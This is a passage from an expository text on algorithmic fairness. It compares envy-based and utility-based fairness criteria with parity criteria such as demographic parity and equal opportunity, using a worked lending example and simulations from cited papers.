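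Hossain and colleagues address this by comparing outcomes instead of rules. Group envy-freeness is violated if women would rather have the decisions that men received. In the example, women's average utility is 0 from their own decisions and would be 1 from the men's, the largest envy possible. An auditor who knows the utilities can check this from the decisions alone, which are often public. Checking preferred treatment requires the classifiers themselves, which companies often keep private.

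### What it costs to compare outcomes

The main advantage of preferred treatment is that it allows unequal approval rates, and the remedy gives this up. If everyone wants a loan, women envy men whenever men are approved at a higher rate, so group envy-freeness applied in both directions is identical to demographic parity. It also excludes the perfectly accurate rules in Zafar and colleagues' example, unless the designer tests for envy only among qualified people, which turns the condition into equal opportunity.

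When people's tastes differ, a company also needs to know their utilities to repair an unfair classifier. Hardt and colleagues reach equal opportunity by adjusting the cut-offs on an existing score. Hossain and colleagues prove that no similar adjustment can guarantee group envy-freeness without access to utilities. Suppose one member of group G sees a certain ad less often than members of group H do on average. G would envy H if that person cared only about that ad and everyone else in G were indifferent between all the ads. A company that doesn't know people's utilities can rule out envy in both directions only by giving everyone in both groups the same lottery over outcomes. To guarantee group equitability, the lottery must also give every outcome an equal chance, which for a loan means tossing a coin for each applicant.

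Comparing outcomes can also be expensive for the decision maker. Suppose one group of 100 users wants only ad P, another group of 100 wants only ad Q, and a company earns 1 each time it shows someone the ad they do not want. Without constraints, it earns 200 and nobody is satisfied. For neither group to envy the other, the first must see P at least as often as the second, and the second must see Q at least as often as the first. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the two groups that see P, both requirements mean that p₁ ≥ p₂. The number of satisfied users, 100p₁ + 100(1 − p₂), is then at least 100, so the company loses at least half its income.

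This is a worst case, in which the company's interests are exactly opposed to its users'. Hossain and colleagues simulated cases in which those interests differ but are not exactly opposed.

### The advertising simulation

Hossain and colleagues simulated a company choosing which of five ads to show each user. Each user had 14 random features, and the users were divided into four equal groups by the value of one feature. The company's losses and the users' utilities were generated separately, as random weighted sums of the features. Hossain and colleagues averaged the results over 40 runs, each with 100 test users.

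They compared classifiers with different aims. One minimised only the company's loss. Others also penalised group envy, unequal average utility or individual envy, and another rewarded high total utility.

| Added aim | Result compared with minimising loss alone |
|---|---|
| Less group envy | Group envy fell by at least about 50% |
| More equal average utility | Differences between groups fell by at least about 30% |
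| Higher total utility | Both kinds of unfairness were low, but the company's loss was much higher |

The classifiers that penalised group envy and individual envy performed very similarly, even though the paper's introduction describes group envy-freeness as much less demanding in practice. The one that penalised individual envy was slightly fairer by both envy measures and slightly more costly to the company. The clearest difference was in computing time, as penalising individual envy took so much longer that Hossain and colleagues left it out of their larger tests.

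The simulation is a weak test of the case for measuring utilities. Each user's five utilities come from the same kind of random sum and add up to 1, so most are close to 0.2 and few users care strongly which ad they see. The training method also used every user's actual utilities, which a real advertiser would have to estimate.

### Parity as equal average utility

We can derive the older parity criteria from equal average utility by fixing the utilities in advance. Ben-Porat and colleagues define a group's welfare as the average utility its members get from loans, counting a refusal as 0. If every loan has a utility of 1, a group's welfare is the share of its members who get loans, so equal welfare is the same as demographic parity.

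For equal opportunity, a loan has a utility of 0 for someone who would default. For someone who would repay, it has a utility of 1 divided by the group's base rate. A group's welfare is then

(share of the group who are qualified and approved) ÷ (share of the group who are qualified),

which is the true positive rate.

In the lending population, this makes the utility of a loan to a good borrower about 1.71 in group 0 and 3 in group 1. The table applies both sets of utilities to the bank's unconstrained decisions, along with a third set in which a default hurts the borrower as much as a repaid loan helps.

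| Utility of a loan | Average in group 0 | Average in group 1 | Equal averages amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for everyone | 0.67 | 0.33 | Demographic parity |
| 1 ÷ base rate for those who would repay, 0 for others | 0.86 | 1 | Equal opportunity |
| 1 for those who would repay, −1 for others | 0.33 | 0.33 | Neither |

The bank makes the same decisions in all three rows. The first two rows repeat the selection rates and true positive rates given earlier. If defaulting is as bad for a borrower as repaying is good, the groups do equally well and the bank has nothing to correct.

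Dividing by the base rate needs a justification, since it makes a loan worth 75% more to a good borrower in group 1 than to one in group 0. Ben-Porat and colleagues explain it as "relative welfare", a common device in economics that sets the highest welfare each group could reach to 1, so that groups are compared by how much of their own maximum they get. Without the division, the bank would have to make the same number of successful loans per head in both groups, and even a bank that predicted every repayment correctly would fail the fairness test whenever base rates differed.

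### When the equivalence holds

Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), derives equal opportunity without dividing by the base rate. A chapter written with Hertweck, Loi and Heitz separates the utility of a decision from who has a claim to it. A decision can have four utilities, depending on whether the person is approved and whether they are qualified. Each parity criterion then corresponds to equal average utility among people with the same claim, provided the relevant utilities are the same in both groups.

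| Criterion | People compared | Condition on the utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Approval has one value and refusal another, whether or not the person is qualified |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified people | Approval and refusal differ in value for them |
| Equalized odds | Qualified people, and separately unqualified people | Approval and refusal differ in value within each set |

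The equal opportunity result follows from one line of algebra. The average utility of a group's qualified members is

value of refusal + (value of approval − value of refusal) × true positive rate.

If approval and refusal each have the same value in both groups, the groups' average utilities are equal exactly when their true positive rates are. This equivalence can fail when the values differ between groups. Suppose approval is worth 1 to all qualified applicants, but refusal is worth 0 in one group, whose members can easily borrow elsewhere, and −1 in the other, whose members have to use an expensive lender. With true positive rates of 80% in both groups, average utility is 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The bank would have to approve 90% of qualified applicants in the second group to make the averages equal.

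Utilities can also vary within a group. Hossain and colleagues describe a proposal by Ramnarayan to equalise the average financial harm to good borrowers who are refused, where the harm depends on the borrower's wealth. If a refusal harms a poor applicant three times as much as a rich one, two groups with the same true positive rate can suffer different amounts of harm. Group equitability can account for these differences because the designer can give each person a different utility.

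The two derivations of equal opportunity leave out people who would default, but for different reasons. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' version, a loan is worth nothing to these people. In Baumann's, it may help or hurt them, but they have no claim to it. Someone who thinks a lender should care about how default harms borrowers would have to reject both.

Baumann's medical example shows that a favourable decision can leave a person worse off. A new drug relieves some cancer patients for the last year of their lives but gives others severe side effects. A year without the burden of cancer has a utility of 0, a year without treatment −0.4, and a year with side effects −0.8. A patient with a 30% chance of avoiding the side effects has an expected utility of −0.56 with the drug, so they are better off without it. If benefit were measured by selection rate, they would still be counted as a beneficiary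 if they received the drug.

Baumann also includes rules from political philosophy that judge the averages by standards other than equality, such as maximising the utility of the worst-off group or requiring every group to reach a minimum. The minimum resembles preferred impact, but the regulator sets it as a level of utility, so it does not depend on a reference policy.

*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) gives a similar definition for any resource that people can receive. Under this definition, two groups are treated fairly if their average utilities are approximately equal. The definition becomes ordinary demographic parity when utility is 1 for receiving the resource and 0 otherwise. The formula as printed adds up a person's utility for every resource, including those they did not receive, so it measures the results of a decision only if unreceived resources have a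 utility of 0.

They also state that group fairness prevents envy between people who differ only in the protected attribute, but their loan example contradicts this. Applicants A, B and C lack the protected attribute and D, E and F have it. The lender approves A, B, E and F, so two thirds of each group get loans. A and D differ only in the protected attribute, but A gets a loan and D does not, so D envies A. Equal averages can still allow this, however carefully the designer measures utility.

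### Finding out what people value

The main difficulty with this approach is that utilities are rarely observed. An envy test requires data on how much people value what they received and how much they would have valued what others received. A lender's records include who repaid, but not what a loan was worth to the borrower or how much a refusal harmed the applicant.

*Envy-Free Classification* argues that people's utilities are easier to learn than the similarity measure individual fairness needs, because utilities can be inferred from people's choices, while it is unclear what data would reveal the similarity measure. In advertising, the paper calls the rate at which users click on an ad "an excellent proxy" for utility. This is plausible for shoe ads but less convincing for job ads, where a click may lead to a career or to nothing. Inferring utilities from choices does not help with bail,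 where defendants do not choose among outcomes.

Ben-Porat and colleagues consider a gap between real and assumed utilities unavoidable and show that it can make a fairness rule harmful. *Preference-Informed Fairness* says its most substantial technical assumption is that preferences are known. Learning preferences requires experiments, such as showing people ads they may not want, and these can conflict with treating people fairly in the meantime. The estimates may also be less accurate for a minority, about whom a company has less data.

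Such errors matter most when the fairness test relies on the same estimates as the classifier. *Preference-Informed Fairness* discusses a website that can show users an ad for either a well-paid technology job or children's toys. Individual fairness, applied to each ad separately, would require the website to show the job ad equally often to equally qualified parents and non-parents. The preference-informed test allows the website to show the toy ad to a qualified parent who prefers it. If the website wrongly infers that mothers prefer the toy ad, it will show them fewer job ads, and a test that uses the inferred preferences will not detect the error.

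## How benefit tests and equal opportunity judge the same lender

A fairness criterion specifies what counts as a benefit and what to compare the amount of benefit with. Ustun and colleagues argue for accuracy as the measure of benefit, and Zafar and colleagues argue against parity as the comparison. Equal opportunity and the version of preferred impact that Zafar and colleagues tested differ on both points. A dispute that seems to be about equality may therefore be about whether a loan to someone who will default is a benefit.

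In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) present a framework that separates the value of a decision from people's claims to it. They acknowledge that envy between groups does not fit neatly into this framework. An auditor can check for equality using only the benefits each group actually receives, but checking for envy also requires knowing what a group would receive with another group's rule or decisions.

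The table arranges the main criteria by the two choices.

| What counts as a benefit | Compared with the other group's level | Compared with the group's own level under the other group's rule | Compared with the group's own level under a reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of any member | Demographic parity | Preferred treatment | Preferred impact |
| Approval of a qualified member | Equal opportunity | Preferred treatment among the qualified | Preferred impact among the qualified |
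| A correct decision | Equal accuracy | Envy-freeness in accuracy | Rationality |
| Whatever people value | Group equitability | Group envy-freeness | A minimum utility set by a benchmark policy |

Group envy-freeness fits its cell only loosely because it compares decisions rather than rules. Equalized odds belongs beside equal opportunity, but it also compares false positive rates.

### Comparing the groups' results

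Ben-Porat and colleagues describe a lending population in which each group has 100 applicants of each of three types. The bank lends to types A and B in group 0 but only to type A in group 1. It fails demographic parity (selection rates of 2/3 in group 0 and 1/3 in group 1), equal opportunity (true positive rates of 6/7 and 1) and equal accuracy (75% and 100%). It also fails equalized odds, because its false positive rates differ as well as its true positive rates (40% and zero).

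Whether the bank passes group equitability depends on how much a loan benefits the borrower. It fails if every loan has a benefit of 1, but passes if a default harms the borrower as much as a repaid loan helps, because the average benefit is then 1/3 in both groups.

### Swapping the rules

For the envy tests, suppose the bank applied each group's rule to the other group.

| Group and rule | Loans | Repaid | Selection rate | True positive rate | Accuracy |
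|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, own rule (types A and B) | 200 | 150 | 2/3 | 6/7 | 75% |
| Group 0, group 1's rule (type A) | 100 | 75 | 1/3 | 3/7 | 58% |
| Group 1, own rule (type A) | 100 | 100 | 1/3 | 1 | 100% |
| Group 1, group 0's rule (types A and B) | 200 | 100 | 2/3 | 1 | 67% |

The bank fails preferred treatment when benefit is the selection rate, because group 1 would get twice as many loans under group 0's rule. All 100 extra loans would go to type B applicants, all of whom would default. The bank passes when benefit is the true positive rate, because good borrowers in group 1 are approved at the same rate under either rule, and those in group 0 are approved more often under their own. It also passes envy-freeness in accuracy, since each group's own rule makes fewer mistakes about its members.

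In this population, preferred treatment by selection rate is equivalent to demographic parity. Both groups have the same mix of types, so a given rule based on type approves the same share of either group. Preferred treatment requires each group's own rule to approve at least as large a share as the other group's rule, which is possible only if the shares are equal. The same proof works for any two groups whose recorded characteristics have the same distribution.

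Preferred treatment therefore allows unequal selection rates only when the groups' records differ, as they did in Zafar and colleagues' example with men and women. In the lending population, the groups' records look alike but predict different outcomes in each group. A bank that must satisfy preferred treatment, measured by selection rate, so has no more freedom there than it would under demographic parity.

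Group envy-freeness depends on utilities in the same way as group equitability. If everyone values a loan at 1, group 1 envies group 0's decisions, but if repaying is worth 1 and defaulting −1, neither group envies the other. A loan is then worth −1/3 to the average member of group 1, because 100 members would gain from one and 200 would lose. Group 0's two-thirds chance of a loan would therefore give group 1 an average of −2/9, and group 1's chances would give group 0 an average of 1/18. Both are below the 1/3 that each group has now.

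If everyone wants a loan, envy between individuals is common, because each of the 300 people the bank refuses envies each of the 300 it approves. *Envy-Free Classification* allows envy greater than β in at most a share α of randomly drawn pairs. At this bank, a random pair shows envy with probability 1/2 × 1/2, so the bank passes only if α is at least 25%.

### Comparing the bank with another policy

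Rationality uses the pooled classifier as its reference. Across both groups, 175 of the 200 type A applicants would repay, compared with 75 of the 200 in type B and 25 of the 200 in type C. A pooled classifier that maximises accuracy therefore lends only to type A. It classifies 58% of group 0 and 100% of group 1 correctly. The bank's rules classify 75% and 100% correctly, so the bank satisfies rationality.

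Preferred impact needs a reference policy with equal selection rates. The most profitable such policy lends to 100 people in each group, which cuts group 0's selection rate from 2/3 to 1/3 and leaves group 1's unchanged. It earns 25 from group 0 and 100 from group 1, for a total of 125, compared with 150 under the unconstrained rule. Adding one loan in each group would lower profit, because it would earn 0.25 in group 0 but lose 2 in group 1. Removing one from each would also lower it, by 0.25 in group 0 and 1 in group 1.

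This is also the most accurate policy with equal selection rates, and it makes the same decisions as the pooled classifier. The unconstrained rule passes the preferred impact test against it because the rule selects 2/3 of group 0, compared with 1/3 under the parity policy, and both select 1/3 of group 1. A regulator could instead choose a parity policy that lends to half of each group. The bank's unconstrained rule would then fail the test because it selects only 1/3 of group 1. If the bank followed the regulator's policy and picked the best applicants in each group, it would earn 37.5.

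The choice of reference policy matters in the same way when the benefit test counts only qualified people. The cheapest equal opportunity policy has a true positive rate of 6/7 in both groups, and the unconstrained rule passes the test when compared with it. Another equal opportunity policy lends to everyone in group 0 and to type A in group 1, which gives every good borrower a loan. The unconstrained rule fails when compared with this policy because it refuses 25 good borrowers in group 0.

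The next table shows the verdicts, arranged by the same two choices. Where the bank fails a standard, the table shows which group does worse than that standard requires. The last row assumes that a default hurts a borrower as much as a repaid loan helps.

| What counts as a benefit | Other group's level | Other group's rule | Cheapest parity policy or pooled classifier | More generous parity policy |
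|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of any member | Fails, group 1 | Fails, group 1 | Passes | Fails, group 1 |
| Approval of a qualified member | Fails, group 0 | Passes | Passes | Fails, group 0 |
| A correct decision | Fails, group 0 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Utility of 1 or −1 | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the last two rows, the bank passes against any reference policy that uses the same information, because no other rule based on type and group could be more accurate for either group or give either group more utility of this kind. This result reflects the mix of applicants as much as the bank's fairness. If each group also had a type of applicant who repaid 60% of the time, the bank would refuse them, and its rule would no longer be the best for either group on these measures.

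### Which criteria imply others

A classifier that applies the same rule to everyone, regardless of group, passes preferred treatment however unequal its results are. In the lending population, for example, the pooled classifier approves 3/7 of good borrowers in group 0 and all of them in group 1. Passing preferred treatment therefore does not guarantee equal opportunity, even when both tests count only qualified people.

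Equal opportunity does not imply preferred treatment either. Under the equal opportunity policy that costs the bank least, it keeps its rule for group 0 and refuses one in seven type A applicants in group 1. This makes both groups' true positive rates 6/7, but all good borrowers in group 1 would get loans under group 0's rule. Demographic parity can also fail preferred treatment. If a lender equalises selection rates by setting a lower cut-off for one group, the other group would usually get more loans at that cut-off.

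A parity classifier satisfies preferred impact relative to itself but not always relative to another parity classifier. For example, the policy that lends to a third of each group fails when the reference policy lends to half of each group. Neither preferred treatment nor preferred impact implies the other. When benefit is measured by selection rate, the bank's unconstrained rule satisfies preferred impact relative to the cheapest parity policy but fails preferred treatment. The pooled classifier satisfies preferred treatment but fails preferred impact relative to the policy that lends to half of each group.

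Requiring an algorithm to be envy-free can also lead back to equal error rates. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) model people who know how an algorithm decides and choose their behaviour accordingly, though the algorithm sees only an imperfect signal of that behaviour. The algorithm is envy-free if nobody, given their own circumstances, would rather belong to the other group. As in preferred treatment, people keep their recorded characteristics when they imagine switching groups, but here they also imagine the algorithm reading their signals with the same accuracy as the other group's.

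Patty and Penn prove that for yes-or-no decisions, if people's preferences do not depend on their group, an algorithm is envy-free exactly when it satisfies equalized odds. If people who behave alike have the same chance of approval in both groups, nobody can gain by switching groups, and any difference in those chances would give someone a reason to switch. The equivalence does not hold when there are three or more possible decisions.

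If everyone wants a loan, the bank fails this test for both groups. A good borrower in group 0 would rather be in group 1, where the chance of a loan is 100% instead of 6/7. A future defaulter in group 1 would rather be in group 0, where the chance is 40% instead of zero. Equalized odds is usually classed as a parity criterion, but individuals' preferences can also justify it.

In a simpler result of this kind, Mendez and Kampik show that people with the same relevant attributes do not envy one another if they all get the same treatment. The bank meets that condition if the relevant attribute is the chance of repayment, because it lends to everyone whose chance is at least 75% and refuses everyone else. It does not meet the condition if the relevant attribute is type, because type B applicants get loans only in group 0.

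### What a reference policy presupposes

Shah distinguishes fairness tests that compare people with one another from tests that give each person or group an entitlement. Preferred impact and rationality are entitlement tests, and the reference policy sets the entitlement. The table compares the bank's unconstrained rule with several possible reference policies, using selection rate as the measure of benefit.

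| Reference policy | What it assumes people are entitled to | Group 0 and group 1 under the reference | Does the bank pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | Nothing | 0, 0 | Yes |
| Current practice | What they already get | 2/3, 1/3 | Yes |
| Pooled classifier | Decisions made without regard to their group | 1/3, 1/3 | Yes |
| Cheapest parity policy | Equality, at the level that suits the bank | 1/3, 1/3 | Yes |
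| Random assignment of 300 loans | An equal chance, whether or not they would repay | 1/2, 1/2 | No |
| Each group's own best policy | The most that the group could get | 1, 1 | No |

Ben-Porat and colleagues measure harm against current practice, so a fairness constraint harms a group if it leaves the group's welfare lower than under the unconstrained rule. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) applies a similar standard to accuracy. It requires that no group have a higher expected loss under a classifier trained for fairness than under one trained without fairness constraints. Comparing a new rule with the existing one is a sensible way to judge a reform, but it cannot show that the existing rule is unfair, because every rule passes when compared with itself. It also protects any advantage a group gained from past discrimination.

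Random assignment is a more demanding baseline. In *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, Saito and Joachims (2022) study websites that rank items for users, such as job candidates for employers. They require every candidate to do at least as well as they would under a random ranking, and at least one to do better. They argue that a website can produce a random ranking without optimising anything, so a candidate who does worse suffers "active harm" and is likely to leave.

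One of their examples, restated here for job candidates, has two employers who each see one of two candidates. Candidate 1's relevance is 0.8 to the first employer and 0.5 to the second. Candidate 2's relevance is 0.3 to the first and 0.4 to the second. A candidate's benefit is their total relevance to the employers who see them.

| What the website does | Benefit to candidate 1 | Benefit to candidate 2 |
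|---|---|---|
| Shows both employers candidate 1 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Gives each candidate exposure in proportion to relevance | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Chooses at random | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Shows candidate 1 to the first employer and candidate 2 to the second | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Exposure in proportion to relevance, which many researchers have recommended as a fair rule, leaves candidate 2 worse off than a random choice would. The last option is better than chance for both candidates, and neither would want to swap places. It also maximises the product of their benefits, the goal Saito and Joachims recommend.

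Both candidates can do better than they would under a random choice because they suit different employers. Two groups of loan applicants can't both do better than chance if everyone wants a loan and the number of loans is fixed. A random draw would give each group the overall selection rate, which is 1/2 when the bank makes 300 loans. If one group exceeds that rate, the other falls below it, so requiring every group to do at least as well as chance is the same as requiring demographic parity. If the test counts only qualified people, the bank easily passes, because a random draw would give loans to half of the good borrowers in each group, while the bank lends to 6/7 of them in one group and all of them in the other.

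A group's entitlement can also depend on what it contributes. Shah gives the example of academic conferences, where authors also review papers. A group of authors is entitled to as much reviewing as its members provide, and it has reason to leave if it could use that share to arrange better reviews for itself. No one has proposed this standard for the bank, but group 1 would have a strong claim under it, since it provides 100 of the bank's 150 in profit and receives a third of the loans.

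### Starting from the worst outcome or the best

A designer can measure how far a policy lifts people above their worst outcome or how far it leaves them below their best. In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) call the first measure improvement and the second regret. They prove that a policy can equalise both measures between two groups only if the groups have the same average distance between worst and best outcomes.

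Benefit tests and equal opportunity can disagree about the bank. Suppose a loan is worth 1 to someone who would repay and 0 to someone who would default. Then everyone's worst outcome is 0, and the best outcome for someone who would repay is 1.

| Average per member | Group 0 | Group 1 | Favoured group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement on the worst outcome | 150/300 = 1/2 | 100/300 = 1/3 | Group 0 |
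| Regret compared with the best outcome | 25/300 = 1/12 | 0 | Group 1 |
| Distance from worst to best | 175/300 = 7/12 | 100/300 = 1/3 | |

Group 0 has more good borrowers, so it both gains more from the bank and misses out on more. Mashiat and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in administrative records from a regional homelessness service. They measured utility as a household's estimated chance of successfully leaving homelessness with each of three kinds of help. They reached opposite conclusions about whether the actual assignments favoured households with children or those without, depending on whether they compared improvement or regret.

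Each group's true positive rate is its improvement divided by the distance from its worst outcome to its best, as in Ben-Porat and colleagues' relative welfare. Equal opportunity can therefore also be described with two reference policies, a bank that refuses everyone and one that approves every good borrower. It requires the groups to be at the same point on the scale between these two policies, whereas preferred impact lets one group move further up than the other.

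In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) use the same kind of scale for prediction errors when all groups share one model. A group's score is zero under a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone, and highest under the best model for that group alone. They choose the model whose lowest group score is highest. If the baseline is one of the available models, that lowest score must be at least zero, so no group does worse than under the baseline.

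Minimising the largest regret gives no such protection. Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of workers in North Dakota from their age. Age was about ten times as informative for non-white workers as for white workers. The model that minimised the largest regret achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers and −74% for white workers, whose predictions were worse than if the model had ignored age. Han and colleagues' own method achieved 57% for both groups. Across 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor, the two groups' possible improvements were within about 25% of each other only 27% of the time.

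Doing no harm relative to a simple baseline is a weaker guarantee than rationality. Most applicants in the lending population would default, so the baseline is to refuse everyone, which is correct for 42% of group 0 and 67% of group 1. If the bank must use the same rule for both groups and follows Han and colleagues' method, it lends to all type A applicants and a random third of type B.

| Single rule for both groups | Accuracy in group 0 | Accuracy in group 1 |
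|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 42% | 67% |
| Pooled classifier (type A only) | 58% | 100% |
| Type A and a third of type B | 64% | 89% |

Each group gets two thirds of its possible improvement, and both do much better than under the baseline. But group 1 loses 11 points compared with the pooled classifier, so whether the rule harms group 1 depends on whether the reference is the baseline or the pooled classifier.

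*Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) rejects any policy if another available one would make some group better off and none worse off, then picks the least unfair of the rest, so it doesn't have to choose a single reference. The result still depends on what counts as a benefit. If the benefit is accuracy, only the bank's current decisions remain, because they are already the most accurate possible for both groups, and the 25-point gap between the groups stays. If the benefit is approval and the bank has exactly 300 loans to give, every way of dividing them between the groups remains, because one group can gain only if the other loses. A policymaker who measures unfairness by the difference in selection rates would then give each group 150.

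## Whether benefit tests favour minority groups

A lender can favour a group by using group membership in its decisions, by holding the group to a lower standard, or by raising the share of its members who get loans. These often occur together, but a lender can do one without the others. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars US lenders from discounting income because it comes from part-time work. If women are more likely than men to work part-time, the ban raises women's approval rate, even though the lender never considers anyone's sex.

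| Policy | Uses group membership | Lower standard for one group | Raises a group's approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting part-time income in full | No | No | Yes, women's |
| Separate rules in Zafar and colleagues' example with men and women | Yes | No | Yes, men's |
| A lower credit-score cut-off for a minority | Yes | Yes | Yes, the minority's |

In the second row, the separate rules approve only qualified men and women. Men's approval rate still rises, from 0% under the single rule to 33%.

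A "lower standard" can mean accepting a less impressive record or accepting a lower chance of repayment. The bank in the lending population does only the first for group 0. It approves type B applicants in group 0 and refuses them in group 1, but it requires the same chance of repayment from both groups.

### The claim about reverse discrimination

Zafar and colleagues argue that preferred treatment avoids charges of both "affirmative action" and "reverse discrimination", because no group as a whole would gain by switching to another group. They do not make this claim for preferred impact.

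The claim is correct for a lender that ranks everyone on one score and varies only the cut-off. Suppose the lender approves members of group a with scores of at least t_a and members of group b with scores of at least t_b, where t_a is lower than t_b. If group b switched to group a's rule, its benefit would change by

B_b(f_a) − B_b(f_b) = share of group b with scores of at least t_a but below t_b.

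Everyone in group b who passes the higher cut-off also passes the lower one, so the switch only adds the people in between. Preferred treatment requires this gain to be zero, so the lender fails the test if even one member of group b falls between the cut-offs. If benefit counts only qualified people, the lender fails if at least one of the members in between is qualified.

A lower cut-off for a minority group will almost always fail this test, and so will equal opportunity when a lender achieves it with group-specific cut-offs, as in this example.

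| Good borrowers | Minority, cut-off 600 | Majority, cut-off 640 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 500 |
| Approved under own cut-off | 70 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Approved under the other group's cut-off | 60 (60%) | 400 (80%) |

The true positive rates are equal, but the majority's good borrowers would do better with the minority's cut-off.

The proof does not depend on which group is larger. A lender that demands higher scores from minority applicants also fails the preferred treatment test, and so does one that sets different cut-offs only to make more money.

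Preferred treatment can also rule out correcting a biased credit score. Suppose scores understate how reliable minority borrowers are, so that a minority applicant with a score of 600 is as likely to repay as a majority applicant with 640. Cut-offs of 600 for the minority and 640 for the majority then apply the same standard of risk to both groups, and a single cut-off would be stricter on the minority. But the majority would get more loans with the minority's cut-off, so the correction violates preferred treatment. Ustun and colleagues' version of envy-freeness, which compares accuracy, would allow the correction if each cut-off produced the fewest errors for its own group.

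### Favouritism that passes preferred treatment

When the groups' rules use different features, a lender can accept worse risks in one group without making the other group prefer that group's rule. In the example with 300 men and 300 women, suppose the men's rule approved all 100 qualified men and 50 unqualified ones, and would approve 20% of the women. The women's own rule approves 67% of them, so they would not prefer the men's rule. The lender satisfies preferred treatment while accepting unqualified men but no unqualified women.

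The bank that Hossain and colleagues describe is a much more extreme case. It passes the benefit test while approving every man and none of the equally deserving women. Women could reasonably call this discrimination. Zafar and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong for group-specific rules in general, though it holds for cut-offs on a shared score.

A classifier can also pass the preferred treatment test and greatly raise the approval rate of the group with the lower rate. In Zafar and colleagues' main experiment on artificial data, the classifier that satisfied both preference tests did so by approving a larger share of each group.

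### Floors for every group

Preferred impact sets a minimum benefit for each group, so a decision maker may have to relax the standard for a group that would otherwise fall short. When Zafar and colleagues imposed preferred impact alone in the same experiment, group 0's rule became so lenient that group 1 would have done better under it. Group 1 could complain that the classifier favoured group 0, but group 0 could answer that its approval rate was still much lower.

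The lending population shows a similar conflict. Suppose a regulator's reference policy is to lend to half of each group. The bank already lends to two thirds of group 0, so the cheapest way to comply is to make 50 more loans in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 200 | 150 |
| Selection rate | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Chance of repayment of the riskiest borrowers | 75% | 0% |
| Bank's profit | 50 | 0 |

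All 50 new borrowers would default, costing the bank 100. The bank now accepts far worse risks in group 1 than in group 0. Yet group 1 would still get more loans under group 0's rule, which would approve two thirds of group 1. Each group can therefore say that the bank favours the other, because group 0 compares the risks the bank accepts, while group 1 compares how many of its members each rule would approve.

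Preferred treatment and preferred impact both protect every group, not only minorities. In Zafar and colleagues' experiment on New York police stops, white pedestrians had the lowest benefit under the classifier without constraints and gained the most from the one that passed both tests.

### Parity as a set of welfare weights

Parity criteria, like benefit tests, do not specify which group is the minority. On the same police data, the parity classifier raised white pedestrians' benefit and lowered black pedestrians' benefit. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) expresses such opposite effects as a difference in how much each group's approvals are worth to society.

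They consider a policymaker who cares about both profit and social welfare. Approving a person brings an expected profit p and changes welfare by w. The policymaker approves the person if

(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0,

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on welfare. Compare this with a lender that cares only about profit but has to satisfy a parity constraint. It approves people in group j whose expected profit is at least t_j. Without the constraint, t_j would be zero for every group. The lender and the policymaker make the same decisions if everyone in group j has the welfare value

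w_j = −t_j × (1 − α)/α.

If the constraint makes the lender accept losses in a group, t_j is negative and the group's welfare value is positive. If the constraint makes the lender turn away profitable applicants, the welfare value is negative, as though lending to them harmed society. Rolf and colleagues call a group disadvantaged if its welfare value is positive and advantaged if it is negative. These labels depend only on the cut-offs, not on a group's size or history.

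The credit scores that Hardt and colleagues used illustrate the result for a population that is 88% white and 12% black. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, so an unconstrained lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Suppose demographic parity led the lender to lower the minimum chance to 75.6% for black applicants and raise it to 80.6% for white applicants. The lender would expect to lose 0.22 on the riskiest black borrower and earn 0.03 on the riskiest white one. If the lender gives profit and welfare equal weight, these decisions imply a welfare value of 0.22 for lending to a black applicant and −0.03 for lending to a white one.

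The black applicants' value is larger because there are fewer of them. Among 10,000 applicants, raising both selection rates by one percentage point adds 12 loans to black applicants and 88 to white applicants. The lender would lose about 2.64 on the loans to black applicants and gain about 2.64 on the loans to white applicants, so it has no reason to change the rates. If there were more black applicants, the same policy would cost the lender more, and it would move the white cut-off further.

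Rolf and colleagues also consider a regulator that allows a limited gap between selection rates. As the regulator narrows the gap, the lender behaves as if it cared more about welfare and less about profit. They prove this for demographic parity with two groups and write that extending the proof to equal opportunity requires "additional mild assumptions". The signs of the welfare values are more informative than their sizes, because several sets of values can produce the same decisions. For example, one set gives −1 to every affected member of the advantaged group and varies the values in the other group, while another gives 1 to every affected member of the disadvantaged group.

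We also can't infer a regulator's motives from the weights that describe its decisions. The regulator might require parity because it distrusts the scores or wants to undo past discrimination, without believing that loans to the advantaged group do any harm.

If the lender can make as many loans as it likes, preferred impact, unlike parity, never requires negative welfare values. The lender may have to approve some unprofitable applicants to reach a group's floor, but refusing profitable ones does not help it reach any group's floor. When the number of loans is fixed, an extra loan to one group means one fewer for another, so preferred impact can also require negative welfare values.

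### Affirmative action

Gajane and Pechenizkiy describe affirmative action in India and the United States as the largest application of demographic parity by number of people affected. These policies address discrimination by caste, race and gender. Critics object that the policies ignore merit and reduce efficiency.

Gajane and Pechenizkiy reply that the first objection assumes selection would otherwise be based on merit, but several studies have found discrimination. On efficiency, they cite a review by Holzer and Neumark that found the evidence against affirmative action "weak at best", and a study in India by Deshpande and Weisskopf that found no loss of efficiency.

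Demographic parity is only loosely related to affirmative action, however. An affirmative action policy usually specifies the groups it is meant to help, and it may select them at a higher rate than everyone else. A university that admitted 30% of applicants from a disadvantaged caste and 20% of other applicants would violate demographic parity. Equal selection rates can also fall short of a policy's aim if few members of the disadvantaged group apply.

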